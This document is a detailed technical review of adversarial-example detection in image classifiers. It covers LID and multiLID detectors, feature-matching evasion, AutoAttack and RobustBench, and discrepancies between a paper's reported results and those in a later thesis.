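In the last hidden layer, the match was close enough to matter for a neighbour-based detector. The altered picture was often the guide's nearest neighbour and lay much closer to it than other images of that class usually lie to their own nearest neighbours. The altered picture and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% of pairs and shared at least two in 95%. In five other networks, all three neighbours matched in 72% to 91% of pairs. But in the second convolutional layer, two-thirds of the original distance remained at a limit of 10, which is such a large mismatch that the bound barely constrains LID.

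The 2018 detector used every layer, including the raw pixels, so matching one late layer would not guarantee evasion. An exact match in one layer would make all later layers match exactly, but not earlier ones. An attacker limited to small perturbations cannot match the pixels of a picture from another class.

In the early layers, however, the attacker can rely on the original picture instead. The bound works with any natural image, and the altered picture stays close to its original in pixel space, so its neighbour distances there must be close to the original's. The middle layers are probably the hardest, because the activations may have moved well away from the original without yet reaching the guide. Ma and colleagues found that LID in the convolutional layers barely distinguished Carlini-Wagner examples from other images, so an imperfect match there may do little to expose the attack.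 But a feature-matching attack changes the activations differently and could be easier to detect.

Sabour and colleagues had mixed results on small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with LeNet, a small network. The attack succeeded with some images, but others required changes so large that traces of the guide image became visible. First-layer matching on MNIST also worked poorly, which shows how hard it can be to copy early activations when the size of the change is limited.

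Tramèr and colleagues had much more success on CIFAR-10, where they matched only the logits. They attacked the detector from *The Odds Are Odd*, which adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. The paper had reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks at a budget of 8/255. The matching attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images, or 10% when it combined ten kinds of noise. When they added a term that made the images more stable under noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the detector's false-alarm rate.

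They argue that matching works because standard attacks leave images either abnormally close to the boundary between classes or classified with abnormally high confidence. Copying a natural image's logits gives the altered image an ordinary level of confidence. It should also give the image an ordinary LID score in the softmax layer, where the score depends largely on the gap between the two highest logits.

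All these attacks matched one layer at a time, and none targeted an LID detector. The experiments did not measure how small δ can become in all 26 layers at once on CIFAR-10. That minimum may depend on how the defender trained the network. Tramèr and colleagues note that matching logits is difficult on networks trained to resist adversarial examples, and they leave open how well a detector would work on such a network.

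## How does multi-scale LID reach near-perfect detection?

LID averages the log ratios of an image's neighbour distances, whereas multiLID keeps each ratio separate. Lorenz and colleagues reported that multiLID had an AUC of 100% on every attack they tried. However, Lorenz's later doctoral thesis, *Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, reports much lower scores for what appears to be the same experiment.

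### One number for each neighbour

Let $d_i$ be the distance from an image $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour in some layer. The multiLID values for that layer are

$$\mathrm{multiLID}_i(x) = -\ln\frac{d_i(x)}{d_k(x)}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, k.$$

The nearest neighbour has the largest value, and the $k$-th always has zero. LID is the inverse of the mean of these values, so they determine LID but can't be recovered from it. Two images with $k = 4$ illustrate this.

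| Distances to the four nearest neighbours | multiLID values | Mean | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20, 3.27, 3.62, 4 | 1.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.375 | 2.67 |
| 2.43, 2.43, 2.43, 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.375 | 2.67 |

The first image has one close neighbour and three distant ones. The second has three neighbours at the same distance and a fourth much farther away, as might happen near a small cluster. LID gives both images the same score, but a classifier that receives all four values can easily tell them apart.

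If neighbour distances followed a power law exactly, keeping the values separate would add nothing. The formula for the probability of the distances, from which the LID estimate comes, depends on the dimension $m$ only through the mean log ratio. The mean therefore already contains everything the ratios reveal about $m$. The expected values also have a fixed shape:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{multiLID}_i\big] = \frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{i+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{k-1}\right).$$

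With $m = 10$ and $k = 20$, this gives about 0.35 for the nearest neighbour, 0.07 for the tenth and 0.005 for the nineteenth. Doubling the dimension halves all of them. Anything multiLID detects beyond LID must therefore come from distances that do not follow the power law, such as those produced by clusters. So multiLID may work by detecting features of the neighbourhood that have little to do with dimension, and it is not a more accurate measure of dimension. The feature-matching bound still applies to it because it is computed from neighbour distances.

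### The layers and the random forest

Lorenz and colleagues made two other changes to the 2018 detector. They argued that a poor choice of layers could hide the signal. Most of their tests used wide residual networks, which group their layers into blocks and add each block's input back to its output. In these networks, they took the activations after the last ReLU in every block, which gave 13 layers in the CIFAR networks and 17 in the larger ImageNet network. In VGG-16, an older design without these shortcuts, they used all 13 activation layers.

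With 20 neighbours and 13 layers, the detector receives 13 × 20 = 260 numbers per image, compared with 13 for plain LID. On ImageNet the same calculation gives 340. One value in every 20 is always zero, which leaves 247 and 323 useful values.

The other change replaced logistic regression with a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the third neighbour's value in the last layer exceeds 0.4, and the forest combines the trees' results into a score. Unlike logistic regression, a forest can flag both high and low values of an input, and can learn to flag a value only in combination with another. Lorenz and colleagues expected this to help because the distributions of LID values in their plots had several peaks and a long tail, and a single weighted sum would separate such values poorly.

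On CIFAR-10, the forest's most important inputs came from the last layers, as in the 2018 work, although the third layer also mattered for the fast gradient method. On ImageNet, logistic regression needed the full list of multiLID values to reach its best AUC on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples, apparently because the signal for these two attacks was spread over many weakly informative values.

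Lorenz and colleagues call multiLID a "white-box detector" because it reads the network's internal activations, not just the image or the network's output. The term can mislead because "white-box attack" usually means the attacker has full access to the target, which is also how the glossary in Lorenz's thesis defines it. In these experiments the attackers had full access to the classifier but ignored the detector, so every attack was oblivious.

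### Thirty tests

Lorenz and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). They trained a wide residual network and a VGG-16 on each CIFAR data set and used a ready-made wide residual network for ImageNet. The residual networks correctly labelled 96% of clean test images on CIFAR-10, 83% on CIFAR-100 and 80% on ImageNet. The reported VGG-16 accuracies are odd because they are higher on CIFAR-100 (81%) than on CIFAR-10 (72%), even though CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes.

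The six attacks were the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method (BIM, which repeats the fast gradient step), projected gradient descent, AutoAttack, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The first four used a perturbation budget of 8/255. DeepFool ran for up to 20 steps and Carlini-Wagner for up to 1,000.

The researchers trained a separate detector for each of the 30 combinations of five networks and six attacks. They drew 2,000 images and used 80% for training, which gave 1,600 clean and 1,600 attacked images. They tested each detector on a balanced set of 400 images. As in 2018, they looked for 20 neighbours in a batch of 100.

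Their description doesn't mention the noisy images that Ma and colleagues used as a control, so these tests may not show whether the detectors would also flag harmless noise.

The table shows plain LID's AUC in per cent, computed from the same layers as multiLID.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, wide residual | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | CIFAR-100, wide residual | CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | ImageNet, wide residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
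| Fast gradient sign | 99.5 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 83.6 | 89.1 |
| BIM | 96.9 | 92.8 | 98.2 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
| Projected gradient descent | 99.1 | 97.5 | 98.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 |
| AutoAttack | 96.7 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 86.8 | 100.0 |
| DeepFool | 94.7 | 87.3 | 60.7 | 60.5 | 60.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 91.2 | 85.2 | 56.3 | 66.0 | 62.0 |

With a random forest, multiLID scored 100.0% on both AUC and F1 in all 30 tests. F1 combines the share of attacked images that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Unlike AUC, F1 depends on the threshold, so a perfect score means that the threshold from training also worked on the test images.

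Plain LID performed close to chance on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Yet Ma and colleagues had found Carlini-Wagner examples among the easiest to detect on their small CIFAR-10 network. The signal varies too much between networks to be a general property of adversarial examples.

Other detectors in the same paper also did well on CIFAR-10. One based on Mahalanobis distance had AUCs between 96.5% and 99.7% on four of the attacks. Another, based on unusual frequency patterns in the activations, scored between 96.9% and 100%. A detector can therefore score highly on this benchmark without using neighbour distances. The ImageNet results for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are more striking, because multiLID appeared to give a perfect signal there while the average of the same values gave almost none.

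### Which change produced the gain?

Lorenz and colleagues tested the three changes in several combinations on the CIFAR-10 wide residual network. For comparison, they used a set of three layers from a 2021 paper by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (a different group from the one that wrote *ML-LOO*). The table gives AUCs as percentages.

| Score | Layers | Classifier | Fast gradient sign | BIM | Projected gradient descent | Carlini-Wagner |
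|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 3 | Logistic regression | 90.29 | 77.79 | 73.79 | 81.20 |
| LID | 13 | Logistic regression | 99.81 | 95.73 | 93.02 | 98.81 |
| multiLID | 3 | Logistic regression | 100.00 | 98.68 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| multiLID | 13 | Logistic regression | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| multiLID | 13 | Random forest | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

Keeping the ratios separate helped most. With only three layers, it raised the AUC for projected gradient descent from 74% to 100%, while adding ten layers to plain LID raised it to 93%. On ImageNet, the separate ratios seem to account for nearly all of the gain. With the same 17 layers, plain LID scored 60.3% on DeepFool, and multiLID with logistic regression scored 99.8%. Replacing logistic regression with the forest only removed the few errors left, raising F1 on that test from 98.3% to 100%.

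The ablation omits plain LID with a random forest trained and tested on the same attack, so we can't tell how much of the gain a more flexible classifier would have achieved with the averaged scores. Keeping the ratios separate also gives the classifier 20 times as many inputs, so the comparison doesn't show that 20 is the right number of ratios or that every ratio matters.

### What zero errors in 400 can establish

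A detector with a small error rate could pass a 400-image test by luck. If it errs on a share $p$ of images, the chance of no errors in 400 independent images is $(1-p)^{400}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/400} \approx \frac{3}{400} = 0.75\%.$$

A perfect result therefore rules out error rates above about 0.75% with 95% confidence.

If the 400 images are 200 clean and 200 attacked ones, the limit rises to about 1.5% for both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Lorenz and colleagues describe the test set as balanced with 400 images, but 20% of 2,000 clean and 2,000 attacked images would be 400 of each kind. They averaged three evaluations with randomly drawn test images, which tightens the limit somewhat. If the draws overlapped, it tightens the limit less than three separate samples would.

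All these limits apply only to new images tested with the same network, data set, attack and attack settings. They also assume that the test measured what it was supposed to measure. Testing more images would lower the statistical limit but would not correct a fault in the procedure, such as a difference in how the detector handled the clean original in the batch.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

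The appendix reports how each detector performed on the five attacks it had not trained on. The table shows percentage accuracy on the wide residual networks, where guessing gives 50%. Both scores use a random forest.

| Trained on | Tested on | CIFAR-10, LID | CIFAR-10, multiLID | ImageNet, LID | ImageNet, multiLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Projected gradient descent | 92.8 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
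| DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | 91.6 | 100.0 | 89.7 | 89.4 |
| Fast gradient sign | Carlini-Wagner | 54.6 | 81.1 | 50.2 | 50.5 |
| Projected gradient descent | Carlini-Wagner | 74.9 | 82.6 | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| DeepFool | BIM | 87.8 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 51.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack | 77.1 | 64.7 | 37.0 | 35.8 |

Detectors transferred well between similar attacks. One group was BIM and projected gradient descent, which take repeated steps within a fixed limit on the size of the change. The other was DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. When detectors were trained on one group and tested on the other, detection on ImageNet was no better than guessing and sometimes worse.

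When both scores used a forest, keeping the ratios separate made almost no difference on unfamiliar attacks. Averaged over all 30 pairs of different attacks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 77% for plain LID and 78% for multiLID. On ImageNet it was 61% and 62%. Lorenz and colleagues say that multiLID transfers significantly better with a forest, which is true compared with multiLID using logistic regression. That version's accuracy was exactly 50% for every pair on CIFAR-10, as it would be if the detector gave every image the same label.

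The AUCs are much higher than the accuracies. A multiLID forest trained on DeepFool and tested on BIM had an AUC of 100% on ImageNet, but its accuracy was only 51.9%. It scored the attacked images above the clean ones, but nearly all the images, clean and attacked, fell on the same side of the threshold. A defender could fix this by moving the threshold, but would need examples of the new attack to know where to put it.

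Logistic regression gave the opposite ranking for the same pair, with an AUC of 0.6%, scoring almost every BIM image as less suspicious than the clean images. This fits the two-cluster picture, in which DeepFool and BIM could shift the distance ratios away from clean values in opposite directions.

The forest's 100% after training on only DeepFool examples is harder to explain. The forest may have learned a pattern that logistic regression cannot express. Or the clean images in the BIM test may also have been in the DeepFool training set. A forest tends to give very low scores to clean images it trained on, so almost any unfamiliar image would rank above them, even if its score stayed below the threshold. That would produce an AUC near 100% and an accuracy near 50%, as in this case.

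Plain LID shows a similar jump. When trained on DeepFool and tested on Carlini-Wagner examples from ImageNet, logistic regression reached an AUC of 61.6% and a forest reached 100%, using the same 17 numbers. If this forest result is sound, averaging hid much less information than the ablation implies. If it comes from repeated images, the forest's transfer AUCs are too high, and the accuracies may be too. Lorenz and colleagues do not say whether the training sets excluded the clean images used in these tests. Splitting the images before attacking them, and keeping every version of an image on the same side of the split, would settle the question.

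### The scores in the later thesis

The third chapter of Lorenz's thesis comes closest to a replication. It describes the same data sets, networks, attacks, layers, batch size and numbers of images, but multiLID no longer reaches 100% on any of the 30 tests. The table shows the thesis's AUCs for the wide residual networks, where multiLID uses a random forest.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, LID | CIFAR-10, multiLID | CIFAR-100, LID | CIFAR-100, multiLID | ImageNet, LID | ImageNet, multiLID |
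|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 95.9 | 97.0 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 71.4 | 79.3 |
| BIM | 86.7 | 96.1 | 95.5 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 94.5 |
| Projected gradient descent | 88.9 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 96.4 |
| AutoAttack | 96.5 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| DeepFool | 94.4 | 97.5 | 57.0 | 74.8 | 54.6 | 52.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 92.8 | 97.9 | 55.1 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 53.4 |

On ImageNet, the AUC for DeepFool fell from 100% to 52.9%, slightly below plain LID's score. The original result's striking gain on minimal attacks disappeared there and was much smaller on CIFAR-100. The results section does not explain the change and still states that multiLID can "perfectly discriminate between benign and adversarial images", which its own tables contradict.

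One visible difference is that the thesis defines each multiLID value as the reciprocal of the negative log ratio, so the $k$-th value would require dividing by zero. This difference in formula is unlikely to explain the lower scores, because taking the reciprocal only reverses the order of the values, and a decision tree that compares each value with a threshold can still make the same splits.

Plain LID's scores changed too, by nearly 18 points for the fast gradient sign method on ImageNet. This suggests that the cause is a step both detectors share, such as preparing the images, recording the activations or finding the neighbours. It doesn't show which step is responsible or which set of scores is right. But the later results are easier to believe, because they don't imply a perfect signal in images where the averaged score shows almost none.

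The thesis still supports a weaker version of the original claim. MultiLID with a forest had a higher AUC than plain LID in 28 of the 30 tests, with the two minimal attacks on ImageNet as the exceptions. But logistic regression on multiLID values had a higher AUC than the forest in 21 of the 30 tests. In the new results for CIFAR-10, multiLID also scored below the Mahalanobis detector on three of the four attacks for which the thesis compares them.

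Other work has reused the method without checking these results. *Detecting Images Generated by Deep Diffusion Models using their Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2023) uses multiLID to recognise synthetic images, which were not made to fool a classifier. It takes eight layers and ten neighbours, giving 80 values per image. xinwong's *An open-source toolkit for Adversarial Example Detection* includes a multiLID program and six other detectors, with a choice of attacks and budgets. Its page lists no detection results, but the toolkit could make an independent test easier to run.

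### The limits the authors stated

Lorenz and colleagues wrote that they did not claim to have solved adversarial-example detection. They noted that they had evaluated each attack separately and with constant settings, following Ma and colleagues. The constant settings matter most for Carlini-Wagner examples, because Lu and colleagues had already shown that changing κ could greatly weaken a plain LID detector. Lorenz and colleagues neither reported nor varied κ, so their results don't show whether separate ratios would prevent this weakening.

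They also wrote that the detector's robustness "under potential disguise mechanisms needs to be verified" before anyone deploys it. They did not run an attack that tried to lower multiLID's score or copy a natural image's activations.

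## What does detecting AutoAttack's images show about security?

AutoAttack is the standard test of how well an image classifier resists adversarial examples, and multiLID detects its images with a reported AUC of 100%. This result doesn't show that multiLID is secure against attackers who try to evade it, because AutoAttack searches for images that fool a classifier without accounting for whether a detector would flag them.

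### What the four attacks optimise

Researchers often overestimated their own defences because they chose poor settings for the attacks they tested. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, responded by building a test with no settings to tune. For a clean image $x$ with correct label $y$, AutoAttack looks for any valid image $x'$ such that

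$$f(x') \ne y \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $f$ is the classifier. It uses four attacks, in this order:

1. APGD-CE is projected gradient descent with an automatic step size. It raises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The steps start at 2ε and halve whenever progress stalls, and the search then resumes from the best image so far.
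2. APGD-T runs the same search with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB-T looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, also with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's output scores, not its gradients.

APGD-T has its own loss because cross-entropy can fail. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient of cross-entropy is so small that a computer may round it to zero. A designer can cause this by multiplying all the logits by a large constant, which doesn't change any label. Croce and Hein therefore divide the gap between logits by their spread:

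$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits, and any constant that multiplies every logit cancels out. APGD-T uses a version of this formula adapted to a chosen target class. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 89.48% under APGD-CE and zero under APGD-T.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and succeeds on an image if any of them fools the classifier. Croce and Hein used it to retest 49 classifiers and found lower accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of them. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

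### Which attack produces the images

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images for which the earlier ones found no adversarial example. If the first attack, APGD-CE, succeeds on an image, the other three never process it. This saves computation without changing the measured accuracy, but it determines which images a detector receives.

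On an undefended network, APGD-CE probably succeeds almost every time. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, attacked a wide residual network that had not been trained against adversarial examples. Ordinary projected gradient descent fooled it on 99.27% of CIFAR-10 images. APGD-CE is usually the stronger attack, so it would have left fewer than 1% of images for AutoAttack's other three attacks. The paper doesn't report how many images came from each attack, but an earlier experiment supports this estimate.

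Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) ran that experiment in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*. They applied all four attacks to every image and tested detectors on each attack separately. Their own detectors use a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into patterns ranging from coarse to fine. A second classifier uses the strength of each pattern to decide whether the image is adversarial. One version applies the transform to the pixels and the other to the network's activations. The table shows F1 scores in per cent for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with logistic regression as the second classifier, and guessing would score about 50%.

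| Attack | Fourier, pixels | Fourier, activations | Plain LID | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 94 | 96 | 53 | 49 |
| APGD-T | 91 | 93 | 47 | 49 |
| FAB-T | 60 | 55 | 49 | 46 |
| Square Attack | 64 | 75 | 48 | 48 |

The Fourier detectors recognised both forms of projected gradient descent but did little better than guessing on FAB-T, which makes only small changes to images. When the four attacks ran in the usual sequence, the activation-based detector, this time using a random forest, scored 99%, so it is unlikely that many of the images came from FAB-T.

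For an undefended network, detecting AutoAttack's images is nearly the same task as detecting images made by projected gradient descent. The order of the attacks also matters, because an attacker who ran FAB-T first could use the same software and budget to produce images that these detectors barely recognise.

Plain LID did no better than guessing on any of the four attacks at CIFAR-10's resolution. In the later multiLID paper, plain LID reached an AUC of 96.7% on the full AutoAttack sequence, also with a wide residual network. AUC and F1 are different measures, and the two experiments may have used different layers. Even so, the gap suggests LID's performance against AutoAttack depends heavily on the set-up.

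### The case against the benchmark

In their 2022 paper, MultiLID's three designers and Dominik Straßel argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 is "unrealistically strong" because it changes images so much that even a simple detector catches nearly all of them. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner fool the same network just as often and are much harder to detect. They conclude that RobustBench is a poor guide to robustness in practice, and that such strong attacks might hold back the development of useful defences.

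To compare attacks, Lorenz and colleagues define an attack success rate under detection (ASRD):

$$\mathrm{ASRD} = \mathrm{FNR} \times \mathrm{ASR}.$$

ASR is the share of images on which the attack fools the network, and FNR is the share of adversarial images that the detector misses. ASRD is their product, so if an attack fools the network on 80% of images and the detector misses a quarter of those, the ASRD is 20%. If FNR is measured only on images that fooled the network, ASRD is the share of all images that both fool the network and evade the detector, which is the rate an attacker cares about.

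The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for the activation-based Fourier detector with a random forest, which they trained separately for each attack. They did not report false alarms, so the last column gives the figures implied by the F1 scores, assuming 300 clean and 300 attacked test images. We assume those numbers because every miss rate is a multiple of 1/300. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Fooled the network | Missed by the detector | ASRD | Clean images flagged (calculated) |
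|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 95.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4 |
| BIM | 99.37 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 7 |
| Projected gradient descent | 99.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9 |
| AutoAttack | 100.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 6 |
| DeepFool | 100.00 | 47.00 | 47.00 | 50 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100.00 | 40.67 | 40.67 | 58 |

The detector missed one of AutoAttack's images, or 0.33%. It caught images from the three simpler gradient attacks about as well, which again suggests that nothing specific to AutoAttack made its images detectable.

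The detector failed on both DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images. It caught 53% of DeepFool images but also flagged about 50% of clean ones, which is barely better than guessing. ASRD doesn't reflect this failure because it ignores false alarms, so a detector that rejected every image would have a perfect ASRD of zero. The difference between the ASRDs of 47% for DeepFool and 41% for Carlini-Wagner probably reflects where the threshold fell, and doesn't show that DeepFool is harder to detect.

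These results show that one Fourier detector recognises attacks that use a large budget but not attacks that minimise the change to the image. Whether an attack is detectable also depends on the detector. The original multiLID paper, for example, reported perfect detection of DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images too, although the scores in Lorenz's thesis were much lower.

### Smaller budgets and larger images

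Lorenz and colleagues anticipated the objection that 8/255 might be too large, so they repeated the AutoAttack tests with smaller budgets, training a new detector for each budget. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with false alarms calculated as before.

| Budget | Fooled the network | Missed by the detector | ASRD | Clean images flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 6 |
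| 4/255 | 100.00 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 22 |
| 2/255 | 94.41 | 16.00 | 15.11 | 29 |
| 1/255 | 56.39 | 33.33 | 18.79 | 46 |
| 0.5/255 | 23.14 | 51.00 | 11.80 | 47 |

Even at its best budget, AutoAttack had a lower ASRD than DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, which the paper counts as further evidence against the benchmark. But the same figures undermine the claim that an attacker limited to 8/255 is easy to stop. The budget is an upper limit, so every image within 1/255 of the original is also within 8/255. An attacker allowed 8/255 can run AutoAttack at 1/255 and evade the whole system on 18.79% of images instead of 0.33%, about 57 times as often. The attacker only has to lower the attack's budget setting and doesn't need to know how the detector works.

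The true figure would probably be higher. The detector at 1/255 was trained on images with that budget, and it flagged nearly half of the clean images. A usable detector would need a higher threshold, so it would miss more attacks.

The paper's other main claim is that results on small images do not carry over to larger ones. At 8/255, gradient attacks became easier to detect as resolution rose. On ImageNet, the pixel-based detector with a random forest missed 11% of AutoAttack images at 32 by 32 pixels, 4.33% at 64 by 64 and 0.67% at 128 by 128, but it missed about half of DeepFool images at every size.

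At smaller budgets, however, higher resolution can help the attacker. On CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits that the network sorted by hair colour, AutoAttack at 1/255 gave these results against the activation-based detector:

| Image size | Fooled the network (%) | Missed by the detector (%) | ASRD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 27.70 | 47.96 | 13.28 |
| 64 × 64 | 69.94 | 43.33 | 30.31 |
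| 128 × 128 | 98.02 | 41.33 | 40.51 |

The detector improved slightly as the images grew, but the attack improved far more. Larger images give the attacker more pixels to change, so a tiny change to each pixel is enough to fool the network. The conclusion that AutoAttack becomes less effective at higher resolutions therefore depends on making the attacker use the full perturbation of 8/255.

### One image out of many

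Let $D(x') = 1$ mean that the detector rejects the image $x'$. A system that combines a classifier with a detector is secure for an image $x$ and budget ε only if

$$f(x') = y \;\;\text{or}\;\; D(x') = 1 \qquad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

For each image $x$ it succeeds on, AutoAttack supplies one adversarial image $x'$. That one image is enough to show that a classifier without a detector is not robust at $x$. Catching it shows only that a detector works on one of an enormous number of points, and an attacker who knew about the detector would look for a different one.

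Training the second classifier on the same attack used for testing makes the result weaker still, because the classifier can rely on by-products of that attack. For example, APGD-CE has no penalty for a large change, so it tends to alter images far more than needed to change the label. A detector can score almost perfectly by recognising this excess, but an attacker can avoid the excess by stopping sooner.

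RobustBench excludes most systems of this kind. Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not solve an optimisation problem while processing an image. They argue that defences lacking any of these properties often make standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust, and need to be tested with attacks tailored to each defence.

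A classifier combined with multiLID would probably break two of these rules. The detector draws its reference minibatch at random, and a random forest's score changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The RobustBench maintainers write on their project page that evaluating robustness in general "requires adaptive attacks" and that the rules make a standardised test possible. They regard AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

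AutoAttack includes a warning for when its own result may be unreliable. It appears when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, brings accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the gradient attacks reached. Croce and colleagues added it after testing a network that kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 7.40% when they restarted Square Attack 30 times. The check uses only the classifier's labels, so it can't show whether an attacker could easily have evaded a separate detector.

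### Changing the test for a detector

Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024), in *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, explain why AutoAttack needs modifying before it can test detectors. One successful attack per image is enough to measure a classifier's accuracy. But a detector has to catch every successful attack, because the attacker can submit any image the detector misses. They therefore ran several attacks on each image and counted a detection only if the detector caught all the successful ones.

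Their detector combines the outputs of four simpler detectors. The table shows how it performed on CIFAR-10 as the test got harder. Every row uses a budget of 0.03125, almost exactly 8/255.

| Test | AUC (%) | Clean images flagged when 95% of attacks are caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent with one loss | 99.1 | 0.9 |
| Three gradient attacks with several losses, all of which the detector must catch | 82.3 | 59.7 |
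| AutoAttack's four attacks, all of which the detector must catch | 75.7 | 61.0 |
| The three gradient attacks, also aimed at the detectors | 40.2 | 98.0 |

Adding more attacks and counting the worst result for each image cut the AUC from 99.1% to 82.3%, even though none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. Aiming the attacks at the four detectors as well cut it to 40.2%, so attacked images now tended to look less suspicious than clean ones. Granese and colleagues note that they designed a way to combine existing detectors, not a new detector meant to withstand adaptive attacks. Their figures don't measure how far multiLID would fall, but they show that a detector can score 99% on a single oblivious attack and still do much worse on harder tests.

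### How other researchers have responded

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, acknowledge the argument that AutoAttack's images are easy to detect but keep RobustBench as their benchmark. This is reasonable because they propose a way to train more robust classifiers, and a separate detector's ability to recognise the test images does not affect how accurately the classifier labels them.

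Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), who compared 326 image classifiers in *Beyond Accuracy*, are more sympathetic to the criticism and cite it as one reason for measuring robustness with the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent instead of AutoAttack. But those two attacks were just as easy to detect in the experiments behind the criticism, so detectability is not a good reason to prefer them.

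Hesse and colleagues' main reason is more convincing. AutoAttack reduced nearly all the classifiers without adversarial training to less than 10% accuracy, which makes them hard to rank. The choice of attack substantially changed the order of the models, but almost none of the study's other conclusions. A weaker attack can therefore be more useful for comparing fragile models, but this doesn't show whether AutoAttack is unrealistic.

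AutoAttack has remained the usual test for classifiers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) applies it to 1,024 images per model. That paper also cites a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which calls for diverse attacks, adaptive attacks, and checks that the attacks have converged. AutoAttack provides diverse attacks and convergence checks automatically, but it does not adapt its attacks to a particular defence. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a comparison of attack software, warns against relying on ready-made attacks without checking them thoroughly.

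Tests of detectors still rely heavily on standard attacks on the classifier. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) uses AutoAttack, projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method at 8/255 and 16/255, along with Carlini-Wagner at κ = 0, the setting where the 2018 LID detector looked strongest. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) uses BIM, projected gradient descent, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) uses a similar set of attacks on classifiers to test 16 detectors originally meant to flag images unlike the training data.

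### Filtering known tools

High detection rates on AutoAttack do support a narrower use, which is filtering out images from attackers who download a public tool and run it with its default settings. Many attackers may do this. A detector trained on the tool's output could reject most of their images, and they would need some effort to discover why. The pixel-based Fourier detector could filter these images without access to the classifier's activations. On CIFAR-10 with a random forest, it missed none of the AutoAttack images at 8/255.

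Whether such a filter is practical depends on how often it flags clean images. If a service received a million images a day, 1,000 of them made by AutoAttack at 8/255, the activation-based detector would, at the rates calculated for it, catch about 997 of the attacks and wrongly flag about 63,000 clean images. Only about one alarm in 64 would be genuine. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but Lorenz and colleagues did not report how many attacks the detector would then miss.

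The filter would also need updating whenever attackers changed their tools or settings. Training on several attacks and budgets together might help, but Lu and colleagues found that the LID detector usually got worse when they trained it on several values of κ at once.

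## What would follow if near-perfect detection held against every attack?

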